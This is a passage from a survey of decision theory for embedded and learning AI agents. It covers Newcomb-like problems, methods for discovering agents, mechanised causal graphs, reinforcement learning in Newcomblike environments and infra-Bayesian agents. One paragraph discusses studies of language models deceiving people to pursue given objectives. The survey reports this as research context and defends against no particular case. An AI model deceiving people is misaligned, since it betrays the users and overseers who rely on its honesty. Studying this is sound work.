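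EDT has a problem when the machines are in different possible worlds. Suppose the two worlds are equally probable. The agent's program runs on the machine in the first world, and a rewritten version that always gives the same answers runs on the machine in the second. If the rewritten program doesn't count as the agent, the agent can rule out the second world, and pressing is worth 1. If it does count, pressing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24.5.

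Oesterheld thought an agent would be wrong to locate itself in every process whose output matches its own, because two programs can produce the same output and still have different experiences. He compared them to two sorting methods that return the same list by different steps. He also suspected that there is no objective fact about which program a physical process runs, as MacAskill later argued with his example of a foreign calculator.

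### Choosing an output instead of an event

Oesterheld thought that an agent could avoid the problem by choosing the output of a computation. To show how, he added to every world an imaginary extra agent with no physical connection to anything in it. The real agent reasons as if it were this extra one and considers what each output would be evidence of. In the two-machine example, the output "press" is evidence that both machines press, so the agent refrains without working out which machine it is.

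Wei Dai commented that UDT already worked like this. He had intended it as a variant of EDT in which an "action" is the fact that a certain piece of source code implements a certain policy. Oesterheld replied that he knew UDT avoided the problem but had a different reason for wanting such a theory. Others had left EDT mainly because of cases like the smoking lesion, which he didn't think refuted it.

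CDT can't use the same device, because the extra agent has no physical effects and so under CDT would be indifferent between all its outputs. A causal version would need a different idea of causation, in which the extra agent's output "logically causes" what the machines do.

Oesterheld's proposal has a drawback even for an evidential agent. The agent never rules out a world because of its own absence from it. In the two-world example, it refuses to press even if the second machine is clearly running a program that is only similar to its own. The agent still has to know which physical events go along with its output. The evidential version gets this from correlations, but FDT needs logical counterfactuals.

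### What an embedded agent lacks

In work that appeared between 2018 and 2020, Demski and Garrabrant treated the difficulty of locating an action as part of a larger problem. They listed four features of embedded agents. These agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kinds of parts as everything else. Each feature removes at least one of the five inputs that EDT and CDT take as given.

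Without fixed channels, there is no given boundary between agent and world, and so no given list of options. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot called Emmy, whose choice is one more fact about her environment. If a second robot has the same code and experiences, Emmy might think she controls one robot or both, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself. Her options could be "this robot turns left" or "both robots turn left".

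An agent smaller than its world lacks suitable probabilities as well as enough computing power. Emmy can't store even one complete and accurate description of her world, so the truth is not among her hypotheses. Bayesian learning can then go wrong permanently. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 40% or that it is 60%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Ten more heads than tails give odds of about 58 to 1, but if the tosses continue long enough, the odds will swing just as far the other way, and then back again. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent without the truth among its hypotheses may also fail to identify causal structure, which CDT needs to know.

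Self-reasoning removes more of the probabilities. When an agent knows what it will do, the usual conditional probabilities are undefined for its other options, as in the five-and-ten problem. Forecasts can also change what they describe. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will look at her map and build something different, so no map she draws can be right. Self-improvement also puts the utility function at risk, because Emmy may change her own goals by mistake.

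An agent made of ordinary parts can't take its utility function for granted either. Emmy might set up a subsystem to make money for some larger purpose. If the subsystem pursues only money, it may propose plans that look merely profitable but would defeat that purpose. The whole system then has no single set of goals to put into the formula.

These obstacles are easy to miss when someone writes a decision problem on paper. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a theorist who tries out different agents in the same problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a place to insert the agent. They consider making this division most of the work. Demski's later definition of a decision problem takes a whole decision procedure as its input, so it assumes this division has already been made.

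Some recent models put the agent inside its world but don't remove this difficulty. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) represents an agent as an automaton that the environment simulates within a finite part of itself. This guarantees that the agent is smaller than its world, but the modeller still specifies which part is the agent. Meulemans and colleagues use universes that describe the agent along with everything else, but their formulas still have separate symbols for the agent's actions and percepts.

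### Finding agents by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), mostly at DeepMind, looked for a way to find the agent without marking it in advance. They count something as an agent if it would adapt its policy to a change in what its actions do. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

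The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so the mouse slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability. By choosing right, the mouse gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, compared with 30% for left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

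To represent this, the researchers draw a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. It has ordinary variables for the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable that determines how its value is set. The mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's policy, and the mechanism behind its position is the chance of slipping. Graphs with these extra variables are called mechanised causal graphs.

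The two kinds of variable correspond to two kinds of experiment. Pushing the mouse to the left on one occasion changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Making the ice more slippery in every trial changes a mechanism, so the mouse can learn about it and adjust its policy. To find the arrows, an experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two, and checks whether the other changes too.

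Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goals from the means it uses to reach them. If the experimenter arranges for the mouse's position to have no effect on whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the slipperiness of the ice, which shows that position mattered only as a means. If instead the mouse's choice has no effect on its position, the mouse stops adapting even to where the cheese is, which shows that it had been adapting for the sake of the consequences.

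Under this method, many machines surprisingly don't count as agents by themselves. An existing thermostat, for example, would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, when a system learns from rewards and its policy is then frozen, Kenton and colleagues generally classify the training process as the agent, because the finished policy doesn't adapt to new effects of its actions.

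The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. One common design for learning systems has a "critic", which estimates the reward for each action, and an "actor", which uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed graph of such a system contains two agents with different goals, and a coarser graph contains one. In another example, a human and a robot have the same utility function, and the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent. By the same rule, it would probably treat the two machines with buttons as a single agent, but that result would reflect how the procedure groups decisions, so it wouldn't settle Oesterheld's question.

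Readers raised further doubts in *discovering agents*, an online discussion of the work. One asked who decides what counts as a policy in a physical system, and whether a spinal reflex would qualify. One of the researchers replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He hoped to define "proper agents", which can adapt without further evolution or training. Roman Leventov objected that people can revise a policy after a single event, but the method treats policies as fixed within each trial.

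Tom Everitt, another of the researchers, answered a question about how much computing the method would need by saying that the work was mainly meant to clarify concepts. He cared that someone could run the experiment in principle. That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it means the method isn't yet a practical way to find agents in an arbitrary system. Researchers are still developing the formalism, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) adapts it to groups and to policies represented by adjustable parameters, such as those of a neural network.

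### Sorting decision theories with the same graphs

Mechanised graphs can also show what decision theories disagree about. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) sorts theories by whether they condition or intervene, and by whether they do so on the action or the policy. As in the formulas Everitt and colleagues used, conditioning treats a variable as evidence, while intervening cuts the arrows leading into it.

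In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both players have the same source code, which determines each player's policy. Under ordinary physical causation, the graph has two chains:

- source code → agent's policy → agent's action → payoff
- source code → twin's policy → twin's action → payoff.

An intervention on the agent's policy changes what happens on its own computer and leaves the twin's computer alone. But someone could instead interpret the intervention as changing how the code works everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical-causal model, and its chains are

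- agent's policy → agent's action → payoff
- agent's policy → twin's policy → twin's action → payoff.

The payoffs from the earlier version of the problem, in which two cooperators get $1,000,000 each, show how the verdicts come about. CDT uses the physical graph and intervenes on the agent's action. This cuts the arrow from the agent's policy, so the twin's probability of cooperating keeps some value *q* whatever the agent does. The values are

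- cooperate: *q* × $1,000,000
- defect: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating. FDT intervenes on the agent's policy in the logical graph. This also changes the twin's policy, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000, as before.

EDT gives the same two numbers as FDT on either graph. It conditions on the agent's action, which is evidence about the agent's policy and therefore about the twin's.

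The graphs make it possible to separate two ideas that FDT combines, updatelessness and logical causation. MacDermott and colleagues combine these ideas in six ways:

| Theory | What it does | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the action and observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the action, given observations | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
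| Updateful FDT | As CDT, but in a logical graph | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the policy | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the policy in a physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervenes on the policy in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box because the agent's policy physically causes the prediction. It still defects against the twin, because the agent's policy has no physical effect on the twin's. So choosing a whole policy is not enough to make twins cooperate.

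The graphs also help to avoid inconsistent problems. Suppose an agent facing the transparent version of Newcomb's problem takes one box if and only if the million is missing. A predictor that forecasts what this agent will do, and fills the box accordingly, is always wrong. In a graph, the prediction would affect the action and the action would determine the prediction, which makes a loop. MacDermott and colleagues recommend making the prediction depend on the agent's policy instead, which removes the loop. The predictor can then forecast what the agent would do on seeing the million.

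### What someone could measure

Each theory also needs different data. EDT requires only observations of what similar agents do in the same situation and how they fare. CDT requires an experimenter to assign actions to such agents at random, without the predictor foreseeing the assignments. Updateless CDT requires random assignment of whole policies.

MacDermott and colleagues don't know of any experiment that would provide the data FDT requires. Nobody can change the output of a piece of code everywhere it runs, including in a predictor's past calculation, while leaving everything else unchanged. They call this an epistemic problem for FDT, because no one has explained how an agent could learn what the theory requires it to know.

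MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only correlations between policies and results, and it seems to disagree with FDT only in cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider poorly defined. This resembles Dai's comment to Oesterheld, although MacDermott and colleagues prefer to classify UDT itself as logical-causal. They acknowledge that the comparison is difficult because neither UDT nor FDT has a complete formal definition.

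To choose between a physical and a logical graph, the modeller must commit to an answer about what "my action" is, so the graphs don't settle that question. In the two-machine example, someone who draws a physical graph and intervenes on machine 1 has already decided that machine 2 is part of the environment.

### Separating an agent's theory from its beliefs

In June 2026 Arvid Sjölander of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden proposed a different way to include the agent. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), he complains that decision theorists rarely distinguish an agent's beliefs from the facts, or define what it means for a theory to do well. He notes that MacDermott and colleagues don't formally distinguish beliefs from facts either. This criticism seems fair, since they use a single graph for both the situation and the agent's view of it. His wider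 complaint that decision theorists use causal diagrams only as informal aids doesn't apply to their graphs, which have precise mathematical definitions.

Sjölander uses structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes and a random term. The random terms cover everything the model leaves unexplained, such as someone's upbringing or a taste for cigarettes. He defines an agent as one complete setting of these terms, so drawing the terms at random amounts to drawing one agent from a population. He adds two variables, one for the decision theory the agent follows and one for its beliefs about the situation.

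To compare theories, he imagines a policymaker who can choose which one everybody follows, and he scores each theory by the average utility that would result. A programmer who accepts CDT in effect tests her designs this way, so a two-boxer could accept the scores without agreeing that they show which choices are rational.

Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the act with the highest utility for itself, instead of the act with the highest average utility for its population. Suppose smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the other 40%. Each person gets a utility of 1 from their better option and 0 from the worse one. If everyone follows CDT with correct population averages, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows personal decision theory, each person does what is best for her and the average is 1.

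Sjölander proves that personal decision theory scores at least as well as any other if the agents' relevant beliefs are correct and the theory affects utility only through the act. But to have correct beliefs in this sense, an agent must know exactly what utility each act would bring, and real agents rarely do. Many causal decision theorists would also say that their theory already tells an agent to use everything it knows about its own case. Sjölander suspects that some of them have meant this, but says he found no clear statement of it.

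His treatment of EDT depends on a similar assumption. In his version, EDT agents use the true averages for smokers and non-smokers in the existing population. If the policymaker then makes everyone follow EDT, they all make the same choice, so the averages may no longer describe them. Demski would call such a problem uncalibrated.

In Newcomb's problem, a person's decision theory can affect the prediction directly, so the proof about personal decision theory doesn't apply. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast two-boxing if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. Sjölander assumes that CDT agents take both boxes and EDT agents take one. CDT then has the higher score if

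Δ < (small prize) / (large prize).

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT is better than CDT when Δ is above 0.001. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, which don't change when the policymaker changes people's decision theory, Δ is 0 and CDT is better by $1,000 per person. If the predictor can examine how people decide and Δ is 0.98, EDT is better by $979,000 per person.

The result supports Neal's point that the predictor's method matters as well as its accuracy, but it doesn't cover the problems with copies. Sjölander's agents act independently of one another, and he leaves interactions between agents for future work.

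### Could an experiment reveal a system's theory?

Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency suggests an experiment for telling EDT from CDT. An experimenter could change how strongly a system's action correlates with something valuable without changing the action's effects. In Newcomb's problem, this means varying the predictor's accuracy. A system that follows EDT should switch to one box when the accuracy passes 50.05%, while one that follows CDT should always take both.

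The inference is only as reliable as the experimenter's knowledge of what the system believes. A CDT agent may take one box because it thinks it could be the predictor's simulation, and an EDT agent may take both because it already knows enough about itself that its choice gives it no new evidence. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives general bounds on what an observer can infer about an AI system's decisions, under the favourable assumption that a well-specified causal model can represent the system's view of the world.

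Even if we knew an agent's beliefs, we couldn't always tell from its choices which decision theory it follows. The six theories that MacDermott and colleagues compare produce only four patterns of choices across their three problems, because EDT makes the same choices as updateful FDT, and updateless EDT makes the same choices as FDT.

XOR blackmail separates EDT from updateful FDT. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000 and explaining that he sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. EDT recommends paying, because paying is evidence that there are no termites, whereas updateful FDT recommends refusing, because her decision doesn't affect whether there are termites. Separating FDT from updateless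 EDT is harder, since the cases on which they seem to disagree may not be well defined.

Existing tests for agency may also miss agents that use the decision theories researchers most want to detect. The proof behind the method of Kenton and colleagues assumes that each agent chooses the best response to everyone else's policy. They describe a game in which one agent's action affects only the other agent's payoff. The first agent's policy can still affect its own payoff, because the other agent adapts to that policy. Their assumptions exclude agents that plan around this influence, as an updateless agent might, and the procedure labels the first agent's decision as a chance event.

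Looking inside a system could help to identify which decision theory it follows. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's paths through a grid with the best possible paths, and tests whether the agent's activations contain information about its distance to the goal and its planned actions. A similar test could check whether a system's forecast of its twin's move changes with the move it is considering. That would help to distinguish CDT from EDT and FDT, but not EDT from FDT, because both would produce the change.

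Researchers would also have to establish where the theory came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) examines experiments in which a language model deceives someone to pursue an objective it was given. None of the designs tested there shows that the objective is the model's own, because the instruction to pursue it is enough to explain the behaviour. The same problem arises when an experimenter tells a system to maximise its money and describes how its twin works. The system's choice may reflect the wording of the instructions more than any decision theory it would use without them.

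## What training produces, from 2017

Most AI systems contain no explicit decision theory. Developers write a learning algorithm, which adjusts the system until it earns high rewards or reproduces its training examples. If the finished system acts as EDT or CDT recommends, this is usually a side effect of training. Researchers have therefore tried to work out which theory common training methods favour.

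### Repeating what was followed by reward

One of the simplest learning rules, which psychologists call the law of effect, is to do whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar situations. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, argues that an agent using this rule in Newcomb-like problems ends up acting as EDT recommends.

Suppose an agent has faced Newcomb's problem 200 times, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and has made each choice 100 times.

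| Choice | Times the million was there | Times it wasn't | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 99 | 1 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | 1 | 99 | $11,000 |

The agent takes one box from then on. Its averages equal the EDT values calculated earlier, because the average reward after an action approaches the expected reward conditional on that action. The agent needs no beliefs about the predictor or about causes. Oesterheld calls the proof trivial, but says people are often surprised to hear EDT described as doing what has worked well in the past.

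Oesterheld shows what this kind of learning leads to. A causal decision theorist can accept the argument and still think the agent has learned to choose badly.

The result also depends on which past situations the agent counts as similar. Given the earlier smoking survey, a learner that pools all the records abstains, but a learner that has the urge to smoke and uses only the records of people who also had it will smoke. The tickle defence works for this learner only if its records show who had the urge.

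Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, had already tried some standard reinforcement learning algorithms on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. These algorithms learn from rewards by trial and error, and in both problems they learned the action with the highest expected utility. The researchers concluded that an agent's decisions depend most on what its designer rewards, and how.

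### The agent's theory and the overseer's

In many training set-ups, a person or another program scores what the agent does. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) examines an agent that chooses whichever action will get the highest score from such an overseer. The score is meant to reflect how much utility the action achieved. If the overseer can't observe this utility directly, it has to estimate it, using either EDT's expected utility or CDT's. The agent can also use either theory to predict its score, so the system contains two decision theories, which may disagree.

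Which one prevails depends on what the overseer sees. Consider Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and suppose that the overseer sees how much money the agent took home. Once it knows the amount, learning what the agent did tells it nothing more about the utility achieved, so both formulas give the same score. An agent that uses EDT expects these scores:

- one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
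- both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

It takes one box. An agent that uses CDT takes both boxes because it reasons that the contents are already fixed, so taking both will raise its score by 1,000.

Now suppose the money goes into an investment the overseer never sees, so the overseer has to base its score on the action alone. An overseer that uses EDT scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. An overseer that uses CDT, and thinks there is a 50% chance the million is there, scores taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000. The agent's action causes its score, so EDT and CDT agree on which action gets the higher score. If the agent knows how the overseer scores, it does what the overseer's theory recommends.

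| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer uses EDT | Overseer uses CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | EDT | One box | One box |
| The money | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Only the action | EDT | One box | Both boxes |
| Only the action | CDT | One box | Both boxes |

If an overseer who accepts CDT sees only the agent's action, she can train it to take both boxes only by giving scores that she doesn't believe are accurate estimates of its earnings. Causal decision theorists agree that someone who has just taken both boxes probably has only $1,000, so her best estimate of what the agent earned is $101,000 if it took both boxes and $900,000 if it took one. If she gives those scores, the agent will learn to take one box.

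Oesterheld advises designers who want the overseer's theory to prevail to have the overseer score each action before seeing its results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow down learning. If the overseer uses both the action and its results, the designers need to make sure the agent and the overseer follow the same theory.

The analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, so it doesn't show which theory the agent would learn. It also leaves out purely logical links, such as the one between two copies of a program, although Oesterheld expects the results to extend to them.

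### Rewards that depend on the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied the learning process itself. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the next reward depends on the agent's situation and action. In their model, which they call a Newcomblike decision process, the reward can also depend directly on the agent's policy.

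They give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving probably turns out better. If a company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The company needed to know the effect of a careful policy, but the experiment measured only the effect of careful actions when other drivers couldn't predict them.

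Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller prizes. Let *p* be the probability with which the agent takes one box. The predictor knows *p* but not what the agent will do on a particular occasion, and it fills the opaque box with probability *p*. The opaque box is worth 10 when it is full, and the other box is always worth 5. The expected rewards are

- for taking one box: 10*p*
- for taking both: 10*p* + 5
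- for the policy as a whole: *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*.

Always taking one box is the best policy, and it earns 10. But at any fixed *p*, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

Bell and colleagues consider agents that learn an estimated reward for each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. Such an agent learns that taking both boxes earns more, so it does this more often. This lowers *p*, which reduces the reward for either action, but taking both boxes still looks better by 5. The agent ends up taking both boxes and earning 5.

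They prove that if such an agent's policy settles down, its estimates for that policy become accurate, and in the limit it takes only the actions with the highest estimates, then the policy it settles on must be ratifiable. Ratifiable here means that every action the agent takes has the highest expected reward given that it follows that policy. If the agent sometimes took a worse action, its estimate for that action would eventually be lower than for the best one, and it would take the worse action less often. The three standard algorithms they consider meet the accuracy condition if they keep trying every action, the size of their learning steps follows a suitable schedule, and small changes in the policy have only small effects on the rewards.

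The only ratifiable policy in this Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes. An agent that stops exploring early might keep taking one box and earn the highest possible reward, but only because it never gets an accurate estimate of the reward for taking both.

### Learning that never settles

Every Newcomblike decision process has a ratifiable policy if small changes in the policy have only small effects, but a learner may never reach it. Bell and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Death in Damascus in which Death knows the agent's probabilities but not which city it will pick. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns an average of 5 and is also the best policy.

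One common kind of learner almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise explores at random. It can't settle on choosing the two cities with equal probability, because it always strongly favours one. Death then goes to that city, the other city starts to look better, and the agent eventually switches. Its choice is predictable at any given moment, so it earns close to 0 most of the time.

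Another kind, the softmax learner, gives each action a probability that rises with its estimate. It starts out choosing almost at random and gradually favours the highest estimates more strongly. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of the problem where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If *x* is the probability of going to Aleppo, going there is worth 10 − 5*x* and staying is worth 10*x*. The two are equal when *x* = 2/3, which is both the ratifiable policy and the best one. They simulated at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds for each setting. The learner reliably found this policy when the randomness in its choices decreased slowly enough, but often failed when it decreased too quickly.

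Slowness doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues devised a "Repellor Problem" with three actions, where the only ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. Near that policy, the reward includes a bonus for actions that the agent takes more often. If the probabilities of the three actions are 34%, 33% and 33%, for example, the expected rewards are about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The agent therefore takes the first action more often and moves away from the only policy on which it could settle. Further away, the bonus disappears. The three actions form a cycle, and each action's reward is the probability of the next one, so whenever one action becomes common, a different one earns a higher reward. Bell and colleagues prove that the softmax learner's policy almost surely never settles.

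Bell and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens in a simpler game. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each move with the same probability as the agent does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. If the agent always played rock, it would always draw, and no policy does better. But while playing rock, it would find that paper wins when it occasionally tries it, and it would switch. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which averages −3. In five simulated runs, the first kind of learner kept moving from one favourite to another, and each cycle took longer than the last. They did not manage to prove that this goes on forever.

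### How reward-following can lead to either choice

Oesterheld argues that learning from rewards leads to one-boxing, but the learners studied in later work by Bell, Oesterheld and two colleagues take both boxes. The two results are compatible.

The difference lies partly in what each predictor can foresee. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts each action with a certain accuracy. When the agent takes one box as an experiment, the predictor has usually foreseen this and put the million in the box, so the agent sees that one-boxing pays. The other predictor knows only how often the agent takes one box. It responds the same way on an experimental round as on any other, so the agent never sees what a policy of one-boxing would earn. Garrabrant found the same problem in agents that use logical induction with forced exploration.

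It also matters whether the agent estimates rewards for actions or for whole policies. An agent that estimates them for policies might follow one policy for 1,000 rounds, then another, and compare the averages. In the version where the opaque box is worth 10, taking both boxes earns 5 a round, choosing at random earns 7.5, and taking one box earns 10, so the agent settles on taking one box.

| What the agent learns to value | Predictor forecasts each action | Predictor knows only the probabilities |
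|---|---|---|
| Actions | One box | Both boxes |
| Policies | One box | One box |

None of this requires the agent to change from EDT to CDT. Like Garrabrant's agent, an agent that follows EDT makes the choice CDT recommends when its action gives it no new evidence about the prediction.

Bell and colleagues think their version of the problem is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while someone with its code works out the probabilities. This seems right when the predictors are other drivers, who know how a car tends to behave but not what it will do next. It is less clearly right when the predictor is a developer, who can sometimes run a copy of the program with the same random numbers and so predict the action itself.

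Bell and colleagues did not study policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and are common in training language models. The simplest of these methods seems to have the same difficulty, because it makes an action more likely when its reward is higher than usual, and in the example above, taking both boxes always earns 5 more than taking one. They mention a possible remedy, learning a function that predicts the reward of an entire policy, but say it isn't yet clear how practical this is.

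### Models that treat their own outputs as evidence

Language models first learn by imitation. They are sequence models, which learn from many examples to predict what comes next. A designer can turn a sequence model into an agent by training it on records of actions and rewards, having it predict the total reward that will follow each available action, and choosing the action with the highest predicted reward. This method applies the EDT formula with learned probabilities.

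In 2021 Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind described how such a model can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The training records come from an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that door, so every door opened in the records has a prize behind it. The model has no information about where the prize is. If it opens the left door and treats this action as it would treat the expert's, it assigns a probability of 100% to the prize being on the left, when the correct probability is 50%. Before acting, it would predict a reward of 1 for either door, so it would choose to open a door, which is worth 0.5 on average, over a guaranteed 0.8.

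Ortega and colleagues recommend that the model treat its own actions as interventions. The probabilities are then

- treating the action as evidence: P(prize on the left | opens left) = 1
- treating it as an intervention: P(prize on the left | do(opens left)) = P(prize on the left) = 0.5.

They also describe a way to train a model to behave like this. The model produces its own actions, and the expert then provides the correct continuation. Training improves the model's prediction of the expert's response but must not reward the model for choosing actions that make the response easier to predict.

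They suggest that the same mistake helps explain why language models make things up. A model may begin a sentence in words that only a confident expert would use, take those words as a sign that the writer knows the subject, and continue in the same way. Oesterheld found this interesting but thought it needed more evidence.

Oesterheld attributes self-delusion to a mismatch between the training data and the conditions in which someone uses the model, although it looks like an argument for CDT. The choice of door always matched the prize in training, but it has nothing to do with where the prize is when the model is used. An agent that knew about this change would use new conditional probabilities, which would give 50% without any mention of causes. He compares the model to a case the tickle defence already covers, in which someone notices that healthy people don't go to the doctor and stays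 at home, without checking how she feels, to get evidence that she is healthy.

On this reading, the error came from the probabilities the agent used, not from EDT. The two theories would disagree only if, once the model was in use, its action were still evidence about something the action doesn't cause. This happens when a predictor has examined the model. The causal remedy also requires someone to know which variables cause which, and Ortega and colleagues assume this information is available.

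### Kosoy's objection

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thinks decision theorists are wrong to treat how an agent chooses actions separately from how it learns a world model. They assume a model of a particular form, such as a causal graph, and argue about what to do given that model. But a realistic agent has to learn everything it knows, and Kosoy argues that a type of model is meaningless without an algorithm for learning models of that type.

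In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent must have found out that the predictor is reliable. Kosoy says that any reinforcement learner that found this out by playing repeatedly would learn to take one box. Its model would link taking one box to finding the million, and it would treat this link as causal even though the choice has no physical influence on what the box contains, so it could reason just as CDT prescribes and still take one box.

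Bell and colleagues showed that Kosoy's claim about "any" reinforcement learner is too strong when the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities. Kosoy herself says that it is harder for an agent to discover what such a predictor responds to. But the result also supports her general point, because the agent's choice depends on how it learns as well as on the rule it applies.

Kosoy's own proposal is to let an agent use incomplete models, which make claims about only part of the world. The agent considers the worst outcome that each model allows and looks for the policy with the best guarantee. She applied this to a repeated version of XOR blackmail. Suppose termites do $1,000,000 of damage in 1% of rounds, and the blackmailer asks for $1,000 as before. A learner that looks only at rounds with a letter finds that paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so it pays. Kosoy's agent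 has two incomplete models to consider:

- "Termites come in 1% of rounds, whatever I do about letters." An agent that always refuses is then guaranteed an average loss of no more than $10,000.
- "If I pay when a letter comes, there are no termites." This fits everything the agent has seen, but it doesn't imply that a letter will come. In the worst case there is no letter and there are termites, so the model guarantees only that the loss won't exceed $1,000,000.

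The first model has the better guarantee, so the agent learns to refuse to pay. Refusing is better on average, since an agent that always paid would receive a letter in 99% of rounds and lose a total of $10,990 per round.

Counterfactual mugging is harder for an agent that learns, because the predictor's behaviour depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed differently, and the agent never observes this. Kosoy suggested letting the agent make commitments that the predictor can see, so that it can learn their consequences. Demski worried that the agent might make foolish commitments before it had learned enough. Kosoy answered that commitments should expire after a limited time.

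Demski agreed that learning and choosing belong together, but he disputed how much repeated play can explain. An agent that expects to face only one more predictor has no future rewards to protect, so it takes both boxes, and a predictor that understands this leaves the opaque box empty. Demski thought that an agent could learn that being predictable is beneficial by reasoning about similar problems, without having faced them. Kosoy replied that the agent would still have to learn somehow that this predictor gets its first forecast right. She was also unsure how a learning agent should handle cooperation with other agents like itself.

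### Infra-Bayesian agents

Kosoy and a collaborator developed the idea of incomplete models into infra-Bayesianism, which they presented in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also leave some uncertainty without probabilities. It then has a set of evaluations instead of one, and the value of a policy is

min over the set of [λ × E(reward) + *b*],

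where each evaluation has its own probability distribution for the expectation E, its own weight λ and its own constant *b*.

The constant *b* represents the value of possibilities that an observation has ruled out, weighted by their probability. Suppose a fair coin pays 10 on heads and 4 on tails, so its expected value is 7. When the agent sees heads, it sets λ to 0.5 and *b* to 0.5 × 4 = 2. The total is 0.5 × 10 + 2, which is still 7. The agent then rescales its evaluations, as a Bayesian agent rescales its probabilities. Because the possibilities that didn't occur still count, the agent continues to rank policies as it did before the toss, much as a UDT agent does.

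In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues reported what they describe as the first working implementation for simple problems. As a check, they gave the agent a single evaluation, which should make it an ordinary Bayesian agent. In four tests, its choices matched a Bayesian agent's exactly.

Their Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor of accuracy α reads *p* and fills the opaque box with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected payoff is therefore

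10 × [*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*).

Expected earnings rise with *p* when α is above 0.55 and fall when it is below. At an accuracy of 90%, always taking one box earns $9 and always taking both earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent took one box whenever α was above 0.55 and both boxes whenever it was below.

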